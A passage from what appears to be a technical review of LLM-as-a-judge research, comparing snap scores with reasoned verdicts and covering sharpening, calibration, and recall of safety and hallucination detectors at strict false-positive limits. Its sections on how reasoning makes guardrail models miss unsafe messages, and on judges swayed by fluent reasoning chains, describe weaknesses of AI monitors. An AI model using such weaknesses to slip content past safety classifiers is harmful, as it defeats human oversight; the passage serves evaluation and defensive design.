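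Kev-4B caught up on JudgeBench when it had a reference answer to compare against. This suggests that much of the benefit of reasoning comes from working out the right answer, so a judge that already has the answer needs reasoning less. Results from Jayarao and colleagues also support this. Without thinking, the 4B model they tested went from 77.1% to 85.7% accuracy in maths and code when given a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 3.5. That gain was a little under half the gain from thinking.

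Reasoning still makes large models more accurate on some tasks. When the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B graded proofs, its agreement with the reference grades rose from 0.72 at minimal reasoning effort to 0.84 at the highest. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on finding omissions in AI-written clinical notes. On 151 pairs, the same prompt scored 0.546 with no reasoning effort and 0.669 with high effort, although the high-effort run also had a far larger token limit. To find an omission, a judge has to check each point in the consultation against the note, which is hard to do in a single step. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that thinking usually improved legal judgements too.

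The gain does not always grow steadily with effort. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested judges that follow an AI agent as it operates a computer and decide at each step whether it has made progress. More effort helped on most measures, but some models did better with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a small budget cuts the reasoning off before it becomes useful. When asked whether a subgoal was still achievable, two of OpenAI's models generally got worse as effort rose, because they too often judged subgoals achievable.

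### What a brief explanation does

The main evidence against reasoning comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi, whose judges either gave the verdict at once or wrote a brief explanation first. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of them trained for long reasoning. When the judges gave ratings and the score was the mean rating, weighted by probability, they were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. The cases combine four judges, two ways of scoring and five sets of test items, so they overlap.

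Explaining sometimes lowered accuracy considerably. When rating answers one at a time, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% on RewardBench without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Most of the loss was in maths and code, where its score fell from 81.9% to 70.2%. In the same category, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's score from 77.1% to 96.1%.

When the judges named the better of two answers instead of rating them, the result mostly reversed. Using the mean, judges were more accurate with an explanation in 13 of 20 cases. In maths and code, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 64.6% without an explanation to 78.3% with one. On the same items, explaining had lowered its accuracy by 12 points when it rated the answers.

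Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers takes more ability than rating one, so small models need to write out their reasoning even though they lose some information by doing so. They need this much less when a single prompt asks for a separate rating of each answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.8% on RewardBench when it rated the answers this way without explaining, and 74.2% when it explained and picked a winner. The first rating seems to act as an intermediate step.

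The most extreme result is from Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically to judge, which fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark when it had to pick a winner without explaining. Guessing would score about 50%, so a result this low may come from the kind of error in reading verdict tokens described earlier. It is weak evidence of how well the model can judge without explaining.

Writing an explanation made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the study. When picking winners on RewardBench, it scored 90.5% without an explanation and 88.6% with one. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled by people, it scored 85.9% without an explanation and 87.3% with one.

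### Judgements of taste

A judge has less to gain from longer reasoning when it can't check the answer. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), models rated the creativity of images and sketches with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on did not meaningfully improve agreement with human ratings, and each model's two sets of ratings were strongly correlated. Large disagreements between the two ratings should therefore be rare, and the average results give no reason to prefer either one.

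*Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared judges on pairs of creative writing. General-purpose language models averaged 53.9% accuracy, hardly better than chance, and their reasoning ability barely correlated with their accuracy (0.08). That correlation is across models, so it doesn't show how turning reasoning on changes a single model's accuracy. The best judge in the test, RM-R1, writes out its reasoning first and scored 81.8% on the English pairs. But its developers had also trained it on human preferences, which may matter more for this kind of judgement than the reasoning.

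*SLMJury* (2026) found that giving a judge more room to reason can make it more accurate in some domains and less accurate in others. It tested 16 small judges with limits of 10 and 8,192 tokens on eight benchmarks that included both checkable and uncheckable tasks. Phi-4, a 14B model, had the highest overall accuracy, 89.55%, with the 10-token limit.

### Why the experiments seem to contradict each other

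Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things. Zhang and colleagues asked their judge to begin with a short explanation even with reasoning mode off, so their "non-reasoning" judge did roughly what the "reasoning" judge did for Wang, Zhang and Choi.

| Study | Judge "without reasoning" | Judge "with reasoning" | Effect of the change on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No text before the verdict | Brief explanation | Mostly lower for ratings; mostly higher when small models pick a winner |
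| Zhang and colleagues | Short explanation | Long trained reasoning | Higher in maths and code; small or negative in safety and knowledge |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on | Higher in all four categories |
| *SLMJury* | Room for 10 tokens | Room for 8,192 tokens | Depends on the domain |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | About 2,400 tokens of reasoning | About 10,400 tokens | None |

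A judge can become less accurate when it writes a paragraph of reasoning instead of none, then regain that accuracy when it writes several pages. A paragraph is long enough to commit the judge to a view but often too short to check a calculation. A user who compares a snap score with a modern reasoning model's verdict is comparing no reasoning with several pages of it, and neither of the first two studies in the table measures that comparison.

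A study meant to test immediate answers may not get them. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the answer that was supposed to be direct. Many models do reason there, and 29 open-weight models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time.

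Ariel and colleagues then measured the gain from reasoning against two baselines: answers they requested without reasoning, and answers they forced by writing the start of the reply themselves and cutting the model off after a few words. With reasoning, the most accurate of their 36 models scored 2.7 points higher than with requested answers and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. In about one in five pairs of models, the model that gained more under one baseline gained less under the other.

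Ariel and colleagues studied models answering questions, but judges are open to the same problem. A snap score is a forced answer, because the software reads the verdict tokens before the model can write anything else. Studies that asked for a bare verdict without forcing one may therefore understate how much reasoning adds over a snap score. The formula needs a D measured against the snap score the user reads, and a new d, since forced answers are likely to disagree with reasoned ones more often.

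The scoring rule alone can determine whether reasoning makes a judge more or less accurate. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers one at a time, explaining raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% if Wang, Zhang and Choi used the most likely rating (the mode), but lowered it from 88.0% to 87.4% if they used the mean. Averaged over all four judges, accuracy was higher without explanations, by 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. They attribute this to sharpening, in which reasoning narrows the distribution of verdicts and removes slight preferences that the mean can reflect. A user who reads only the written rating doesn't see those preferences anyway, and so loses less by letting the judge explain.

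The evidence is mixed for another common explanation, model strength. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. They counted the pairs for which swapping the two answers failed to reverse the verdict, then repeated the test without explanations.

On easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, ten of the thirteen judges were less consistent without explanations. Llama-3.1-8B's share of inconsistent pairs rose from 22.1% to 36.4%. On hard pairs, where one model had written all six answers, seven judges were less consistent without explanations and six were more consistent. Qwen3-30B's share of inconsistent pairs rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%.

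Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models suffer more from losing the explanation on hard pairs. Yet GPT-4o-mini, the second least consistent of the thirteen judges on those pairs, became more consistent without it, improving from 50.2% to 41.7%. Some of the strong judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reason before replying regardless of the prompt, so the test removed only their visible explanation. The test also measures consistency rather than accuracy. Less consistent judges made more errors on labelled pairs, but a judge can prefer the wrong answer in both orders.

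Some papers use "judging with reasoning" for a different experiment, in which the judge sees the reasoning of the model it is judging. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave judges either a bare answer to a factual question or the answer with the reasoning that led to it. On one set of questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of them when it saw the answer alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% when it saw the reasoning. These results are about how easily fluent text persuades a judge, not what a judge gains from its own reasoning. They are still a good reason to keep the material in the prompt identical when comparing a snap score with a reasoned verdict.

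### Two disputes in detail

Zhang and colleagues print two JudgeBench items on which the modes disagreed, one won by each side. The first concerns how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and the last of them, 49, is 7 × 7 and so contributes a second factor. The count is

⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

where the brackets mean rounding down. Answer A had this right, and answer B had missed the extra factor. With reasoning off, the judge chose B because its explanation was more detailed, even though it had noticed an error in how B handled 49. With reasoning on, it did the sum, got 8, saw that B's count was too low and chose A.

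The second item is a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. With reasoning off, the judge called both answers thorough and accurate. It credited answer B with identifying options D, G and I as correct, and preferred B because it was more detailed and settled on a single option, D, as the user had asked. The benchmark also labels B the better answer. With reasoning on, the judge decided the right option was I, a 128 Hz tuning fork. It marked B down for choosing D and for not fully explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz, and chose answer A.

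Zhang and colleagues give the second item as an example of reasoning that widens an evaluation's scope and brings in irrelevant points. The complaint about 256 Hz fits that description, but the judge's main step was sensible. It worked through which option was correct, as it had with the factorial, and got the answer wrong. Reasoning can carry out a calculation that a quick verdict skips, but it can't supply a medical fact the model hasn't learned. That may be why the gains are so small on knowledge questions, which make up half of JudgeBench.

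With reasoning off, the judge praised B for its detail in both items. This led to the right answer once and the wrong answer once, so the judge's success on the tuning-fork question is weak evidence of good judgement. A user reading both disputes without the answer key would have found the reasoned verdict more convincing each time.

The modes agreed on the third printed example. One answer attributes the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other, wrongly, to copper oxide. The error is obvious without reasoning, so reasoning only added computation.

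### How reasoning can spoil a verdict

Reasoning can make people's judgments less accurate too. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported in 1991 that people who analysed why they liked different jams gave ratings that agreed less with those of experts. The 2024 paper "Mind Your Step (by Step)" tested language models on tasks where deliberation makes people perform worse, and found that reasoning also lowered the models' accuracy on some of them.

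For models, the usual explanation is overthinking, in which a model loses a right answer by continuing to reason. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) describes this in sentiment classification. Given a clearly positive film review, a reasoning model would look for something negative to weigh against the praise, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally choose the wrong label as a result. The same care helped when the model had to choose among 27 emotions, where a small detail can separate disappointment from sadness.

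The largest loss that Huang and Wang report, 19.9 points on film reviews, overstates the harm from reasoning because it compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which are separate models. The gap also vanished when the prompt included examples. When Huang and Wang switched thinking on and off within the same model, thinking helped in 9 of 14 comparisons on film reviews, 6 of 14 on five-level product ratings, and 12 of 14 on emotions.

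Longer reasoning can also make a model less accurate. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of problem solving rather than judging, the researchers controlled how long a model reasoned by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop early. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this happened sooner on easier problems. A model left to stop on its own may never reach that point. Still, the finding is some reason to doubt a judge that reverses its snap score after writing thousands of tokens about a simple comparison.

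A list of the kinds of item that make one judge overthink would probably not carry over to another judge. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), another study of problem solving, found that 86% to 94% of the items that caused overthinking did so in only one of the models tested. A user who changes the judge model should therefore measure D and d again.

Reasoning may also fail when the material changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that think before answering with judges that only answer, using both to supply rewards for training another model. The thinking judges did better on fixed tests, but the answer-only judges generally produced better models. One hypothesis in the paper is that a thinking judge learns arguments that fit its training examples and become unreliable as the trained model's outputs drift away from those examples.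 The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so thinking may not be the cause. Either way, a D measured on a fixed test may not hold once the judge's verdicts are used to train the model it judges.

A snap score and a reasoned verdict can agree and both be wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B weigh sources of information, with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models gave weight to a source whose method sounded respectable and almost entirely ignored whether its numbers made sense, so reasoning did not correct the error. When both verdicts share an error like this, a user who sends only the disagreements to a human reader will miss it.

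## What reasoning does to the score when false alarms are costly

Reasoning can make a judge's verdicts more accurate but its score worse at ranking unsafe messages above nearly all the safe ones. A judge that screens for unsafe messages under a strict limit on false alarms needs that ranking as well as accurate verdicts.

### Sharpening

Before a judge writes anything, its probabilities reflect all the lines of thought it might follow. Suppose it is rating an answer out of 10 and would notice a wrong date in half of the chains of thought it might write. It puts 0.50 on a rating of 6 and 0.50 on a rating of 8. Then it writes one chain, which includes "the date is wrong." The model predicts each token from the text so far, so a rating of 8 loses almost all its probability. At the verdict, the judge puts 0.95 on 6 and 0.05 on 8. This narrowing, called sharpening, has reduced the standard deviation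 of the rating from 1.00 to 0.44.

If the judge's probabilities are coherent, a standard identity shows where the rest of the spread went:

variance before reasoning = average variance after reasoning + variance between chains

The last term is the variance of the mean ratings that different chains lead to. In the example, 1.00 = 0.19 + 0.81. A user who samples one chain sees only the 0.19 and misses the 0.81, which would have shown how easily the judge could have reached the other rating.

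Wang and colleagues measured sharpening in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with all verdicts rescaled from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o rated single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its score distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, or about 0.8 and 0.3 of a point on their nine-point scale. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002. The distribution was narrower with an explanation in all 12 combinations of judge, task and benchmark.

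After a judge reasons, the right verdict can no longer be among its most likely tokens. Xu looked at 57 cases in which a fact-checking judge chose one side but the benchmark's answer was that the evidence conflicted. "Conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of these cases.

### Higher accuracy, lower recall

In 2025, Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested how reasoning affects detectors. In their safety task, a model decides whether a prompt or a response is unsafe. In their hallucination task, it decides whether an answer sticks to the documents supplied with the question.

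They tested five general models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and three models trained to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs). They also tested three fine-tuned detectors: a Llama-3-8B for safety, and Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B for hallucinations. To stop the reasoning models from reasoning, they started the reply with an empty thinking block. They read the probabilities of the two labels in both modes as described earlier.

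| Task and model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives without reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Safety, DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen version) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
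| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| Hallucination, K2-Think | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

Counting every model on every task it performed gives 19 comparisons. With reasoning, accuracy was higher in 16 of them, but recall at 1% false positives was lower in all 19. The loss in recall ranged from about 1 point to 26.

When the fine-tuned safety model reasoned, it caught none of the harmful responses on XSTest, one of the safety benchmarks, with the threshold raised to allow 1% false positives. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at the same limit. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it caught 97.4% with reasoning, but it also flagged 17.9% of the harmless responses. The wording of the labels doesn't explain why reasoning generally lowers recall when few false positives are allowed. Chegini and colleagues repeated part of the test with "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", and then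 with "safe" and "unsafe", and recall was still lower with reasoning.

A higher AUROC can hide a loss of recall at low false-positive rates. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921, but recall at 1% false positives fell by more than 12 points. Recall was the same with and without reasoning at a limit of 3%, and at 15% it was higher with reasoning, at 84.8% against 77.4%. For the fine-tuned safety model, reasoning still lowered recall at a limit of 5%, from 62.6% to 46.0%. Users therefore have to find the limit at which reasoning starts to help with their own data.

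### How a more accurate judge can catch less

Here are invented scores for ten messages, each score being the probability of "unsafe".

| Message | Snap score | Post-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 0.95 | 0.990 |
| Unsafe 2 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| Unsafe 3 | 0.80 | 0.980 |
| Unsafe 4 | 0.45 | 0.970 |
| Unsafe 5 | 0.40 | 0.960 |
| Safe 1 | 0.70 | 0.995 |
| Safe 2 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| Safe 3 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
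| Safe 4 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Safe 5 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the snap score misses two unsafe messages and flags two safe ones, so it classifies six of the ten correctly. The post-reasoning score classifies nine correctly, with Safe 1 the only error.

Suppose the user can accept no false alarms. The threshold on the snap score must then be just above 0.70, which still catches three of the five unsafe messages. The threshold on the post-reasoning score must be above 0.995, which catches none. Reasoning corrected three errors, but it left one safe message with the highest score in the table, and that message sets the threshold when the limit on false alarms is strict.

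This happens when wrong scores overtake right ones, as Safe 1's does, or when scores tie. Extreme scores alone don't cause it, since they can still be in the right order. Rounding can create ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, any probability above about 0.998 becomes exactly 1. A user can avoid this rounding by calculating the gap between the two logits at higher precision and ranking by that gap.

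### How confidence builds during reasoning

Chegini and colleagues traced the source of the confident errors by cutting the reasoning off after each token. For a harmless request for the script of a one-minute YouTube video about making money with AI tools, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%.

The probability fell to about zero while the model described a creative project that might be educational. After the word "However", it swung between 11% and 91% within one sentence. The probability stayed at 95% or above once the model mentioned scams and get-rich-quick schemes. The request hadn't mentioned scams, but the model introduced them and made its later predictions as if they were part of the case. Single readings are noisy because the model has to answer mid-sentence, and the reading after one early word was 96%.

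Chegini and colleagues then averaged these curves over many false positives. In both tasks, the average probability of the wrong label climbed steadily to nearly 100%. Part of that climb follows from how they chose the cases, because an item counts as a false positive only if it finishes above 50%, but this doesn't explain why the curves rose so far beyond that threshold. The fine-tuned safety model's scores also point to sharpening. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the wrong ones, while without reasoning more were between 0.3 and 0.7.

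A large rise in confidence is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning found something. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for models solving problems. After each step of reasoning, the researchers sampled five final answers and calculated their entropy, a measure of how much the answers varied. The total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.06), but the odds of a right answer were 2.5 times as high when entropy did not rise at any step.

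If that result carries over to judges, it is evidence against gradual reversals. A judge that moves gradually from 0.90 on A to 0.03 has to pass through 0.50, where entropy is highest, so its entropy must rise before it falls.

### Where reasoning wins at a strict limit

Reasoning was much better on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19. At 1% false positives, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the hallucinated answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning model's few false alarms on this benchmark. At the ordinary threshold, it flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers, so there were few confident errors for a strict threshold to exclude. The other two reasoning models also did better with reasoning on CovidQA.

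The user can therefore check a reasoning judge without any probabilities, by running it on labelled negatives and measuring the share it flags. If that share is within the false-alarm limit, the user can take the written verdicts as they are. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B's written verdicts meet a 3% limit and catch 92.0% of the hallucinations, compared with 63.2% for the snap score at that limit. If the share is too high, the user needs a stricter threshold, which is hard to set on a sharpened score and impossible to set on the written verdict, because the verdict is what Gulati and Wunder call a "one-bit degradation" of the probability.

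Reasoning can also do better because the snap score is poor. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances, QwQ-32B was right 60.2% of the time without reasoning. When false positives were limited to 15%, it caught 29.6% of the hallucinations without reasoning and 92.0% with it.

Putting the threshold into the prompt can also reduce false alarms. Chegini and colleagues told the safety models to answer "unsafe" only if their certainty reached a set level, and tried levels from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, requiring 90% certainty raised recall at 1% false positives from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction made less difference without reasoning.

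The instruction only partly fixes the problem. In the main experiment, QwQ-32B caught 49.7% on ToxicChat without reasoning or any such instruction, which is still more than 40.1%. K2-Think caught 49.4% under the same conditions, and the instruction raised its reasoning mode above that. The comparison is rough because the starting figures differ by a few points between the two experiments. Across the benchmarks, Chegini and colleagues found that the models still did better at the strict limit without reasoning. They had more success averaging the scores from both modes, which a later section covers.

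### Later studies

Work published in 2026 mostly supports the finding about strict thresholds, but gives less support to the idea that reasoning makes detectors more accurate.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same data, one to reason before its verdict and one to give only the verdict. Their F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are right, were almost the same, at 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested judges that look for attempts to manipulate a model through its prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, every model had a lower F1 with thinking on, although the models had only a small budget for thinking.

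A difference in training may explain why Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning improved safety detection and Na didn't. Both trained on GuardReasoner, a set of safety examples with written reasoning. Chegini and colleagues trained one model to reason, then stopped it from reasoning during the test. Without reasoning, it was 3.1 points less accurate than the original Llama-3-8B. Na trained separate models to answer with and without reasoning. Some of the rise from 76.9% to 80.6% that Chegini and colleagues saw may therefore come from testing their model without reasoning, which it hadn't been trained to do.

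Na found that a reasoning detector had 10.1% recall at a 1% false positive rate, while a small classifier that doesn't reason had 44.8%. These results are close to Chegini and colleagues' 13.8% and 40.0%, but unlike theirs, Na's two detectors have different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Na's controlled comparison measured only F1.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same weakness in a detector that reads both images and text. After reasoning, 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, and at 1% false positives it kept only about 10% of its recall. Averaging over several chains of thought would probably not restore the spread of scores, because when Na sampled the reasoning repeatedly, two chains for the same text led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time. The variance between chains in the identity given earlier was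 also small, so the detector's certainty did not come only from sampling one chain.

Repeated sampling has a related weakness in problem solving. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured confidence by the agreement between several answers. For models with 32 billion parameters on unfamiliar kinds of problem, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.893 without reasoning and 0.830 with it, where 1 is perfect. The gap was smaller on familiar problems, and agreement worked better without reasoning on only three of the five datasets.

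The same paper derives a ceiling for such scores, which also applies to judges that choose between two verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on a share a of the items, knows the answer to a share K, and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right. No confidence signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a, where K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

With two verdicts, c is 0.5. A judge that is right 80% of the time has a ceiling of 0.875, and one that is right 90% of the time has a ceiling of 0.944. If reasoning makes a judge more accurate, its confidence should therefore get better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. In the study's four comparisons, the reasoning models fell further short of their ceilings than the other models did.

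### What this means for a conflict

Suppose a company uses the fine-tuned safety model from the Apple experiments, and the snap score and reasoned verdict disagree about whether a message is unsafe. Without other information, the reasoned verdict is more likely to be right. By the formula in the previous section, accuracies of 76.9% for the snap score and 80.6% for the reasoned verdict mean that the reasoned verdict is right in at least 54% of such disagreements.

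Suppose the company must filter 10,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe, and the model performs as it did on the benchmarks. If the company acts on every reasoned verdict, it catches 77 unsafe messages but blocks about 1,500 safe ones, because the model's false positive rate with reasoning was 15.3%. If it can block at most 99 safe messages, the post-reasoning score catches 14 unsafe messages and the snap score catches 40. The company should use the snap score, even though the reasoned verdict is more often right about a single message.

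It also matters whether reasoning changes a verdict to safe or to unsafe. Chegini and colleagues counted how the verdicts of the original Llama-3-8B changed on safe items. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 of them. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, so the reasoned verdict was right in 92% of the disagreements on safe items. Yet reasoning lowered the model's overall accuracy in safety detection from 80.0% to 77.7%. If both results cover the same items, reasoning must have added more errors on unsafe items than it removed on safe ones. It is therefore worth measuring separately how often the reasoned verdict is right when it clears a message and when it flags one.

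Setting a strict threshold also takes many messages labelled safe. With 100 safe messages, a 1% limit allows one false alarm, so the threshold depends on the two highest-scoring safe messages in the sample. With 1,000, the limit allows ten false alarms, and one unusual message affects the threshold much less.

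## Token probability or stated confidence

In the running case, the snap score puts 0.90 on A, but the judge ends by writing that it is 95% confident in B. The higher number alone doesn't justify overruling the snap score, because neither number is a measured error rate. The user needs to know whether the judge is right more often when it writes 95% than when it writes 80%, and whether a token probability would better separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

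Researchers have reached different answers for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model rate a proposed answer as true or false, and concluded in their title that language models "(mostly) know what they know". Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence a model writes out was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling its answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than written confidence, and Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token probabilities for less common questions. These studies used different models and questions, but *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, by Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang, shows that how researchers read the token probability can be enough to change which method does better.

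### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on short questions from four datasets, making 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, which was the stated confidence. They then changed only the text before each answer when calculating its token score, and kept the answers, stated confidences and marking fixed.

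Their token score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. They calculated it once after the bare question and the word "Answer:", and once after the prompt that had produced the answer.

| Score for the same answers | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
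| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

A researcher would conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better if they used the bare question, but that the token score does if they used the original prompt. The token score's AUROC was higher after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. In 13 of them, the better signal changed with the prompt, and in 8 of those 13 the lead was statistically clear with both prompts.

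The two ECEs are nearly equal even though the average token score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. The score was below the model's accuracy in 18 combinations with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt, but the errors happened to be about the same size. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore mean something quite different in the two contexts.

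Most of the change in ranking came from the instructions. With the bare question, stated confidence beat token probability by 0.134 in AUROC. When "Answer:" was moved from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply, the lead was 0.153. Telling the model to give only a short answer put stated confidence behind by 0.019, and the full prompt, which also asked for a probability, put it behind by 0.055. The cause is probably the fault described earlier, in which a chat model opens its reply with something other than the answer.

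The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. However, none of the models acted as a judge or reasoned before answering. In the test closest to judging, the models chose from a list of options and replied with a letter. Context changed the AUROC difference between the two signals by only 0.043 on average there, and never changed which signal was better. Even the plain prompt in that test asked for only a letter. A judge that has to reply "A" or "B" may therefore be less sensitive to context than the main results suggest. Context could still affect calibration, since for Qwen3.5-9B the difference in ECE between the two signals shifted by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

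### Which token score belongs to which verdict

A judge's token score should be read in the context that produced the verdict, including any reasoning. In the running case, the judge wrote "B" after reasoning, so the matching score is the post-reasoning 0.97. The snap score belongs to the "A" that the judge would have given immediately. It can serve as a second opinion, but the 0.10 it implies for B is not the judge's confidence in its written verdict.

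The stated 95% should therefore be compared with 0.97. The two are close, but both come from the same chain of thought, so their agreement doesn't settle the conflict with the snap score.

The user should also record the context: the full prompt, the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply), any opening words the user wrote for the judge, and the tokens that count towards each verdict. If any of these changes, the user has to set thresholds again. Kim and Kang found that a calibration curve fitted in one context did not carry over to the other.

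A user might try to settle the conflict by asking the judge how confident it is in A and then in B. Kim and Kang tested something similar by having models rate answers. The models stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong one. They stated equal confidence in 46% of pairs and more confidence in the wrong answer in 22%. Wording had a larger effect. When an answer had two correct forms, such as a name and an alias, the models stated 0.114 more confidence in the dataset's main form than in the first alias.

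On questions they had got wrong, the models also gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's, although nobody told them who had written either. A judge that has already written "B" may similarly favour B when asked to rate both verdicts.

### Round numbers and strict thresholds

Studies of detectors provide more direct evidence. Chegini and colleagues asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B to label messages as safe or unsafe and give a confidence from 0 to 100. They took both the token probability and the stated confidence from the same prompt, and measured recall at a 1% false positive rate, averaged over nine safety benchmarks.

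| QwQ-32B | Token score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| With reasoning | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, the token score caught three times as many unsafe messages as stated confidence. With reasoning, their averages are close, but they differ more on individual benchmarks. On OpenAI's moderation set, stated confidence caught 29.0% of unsafe messages and the token score caught 6.7%. Stated confidence also did slightly better on two other benchmarks. However, stated confidence caught nothing on four of the nine benchmarks, and on XSTest it caught 42.3%, compared with 73.1% for the token score.

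The prompt may have affected the token score here too. In the main experiment, which used the same benchmarks but didn't ask for a confidence, the post-reasoning score caught 8.1%, about half as much. The prompts may have differed in other ways, so asking for a confidence may not explain the whole gain.

The two signals ranked the messages similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Some of that agreement comes from the label, because "unsafe, 95%" and "safe, 95%" are at opposite ends of the scale under either signal. Results at a strict threshold, however, depend on the order of the few messages at the top. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidence fails there because models write only a few distinct numbers. They did not test this explanation, but an earlier example showed that ties between scores can ruin recall at a strict limit.

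Suppose that, for the same 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe messages, the judge writes "unsafe, 100%" for 4 safe and 20 unsafe messages, and "unsafe, 95%" for another 36 safe and 50 unsafe. The limit is again 10 false alarms. Flagging only the messages at 100% catches 20 unsafe messages. Flagging those at 95% as well would catch 70, but with 40 false alarms. No threshold lies in between, so the user can catch only 20 within the limit. Flagging a random sixth of the messages at 95% would use up the remaining six false alarms on average and raise the catch to about 28. A token score could do better if, among the messages at 95%, it ranked the unsafe ones above the safe ones.

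### Results from judges

Neither token probability nor stated confidence was always better on the production checks at Indeed. The table shows AUROCs from Qi and colleagues for the four checks on which they measured stated confidence, all with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The last column is for a score calculated from the text of the judge's reasoning, which a later section describes.

| Check | Verdict-token probability | Stated confidence | Score from the reasoning text |
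|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text make claims about the candidate? | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Are those claims accurate? | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Are the skills it mentions relevant? | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Does it avoid exaggerated promises? | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

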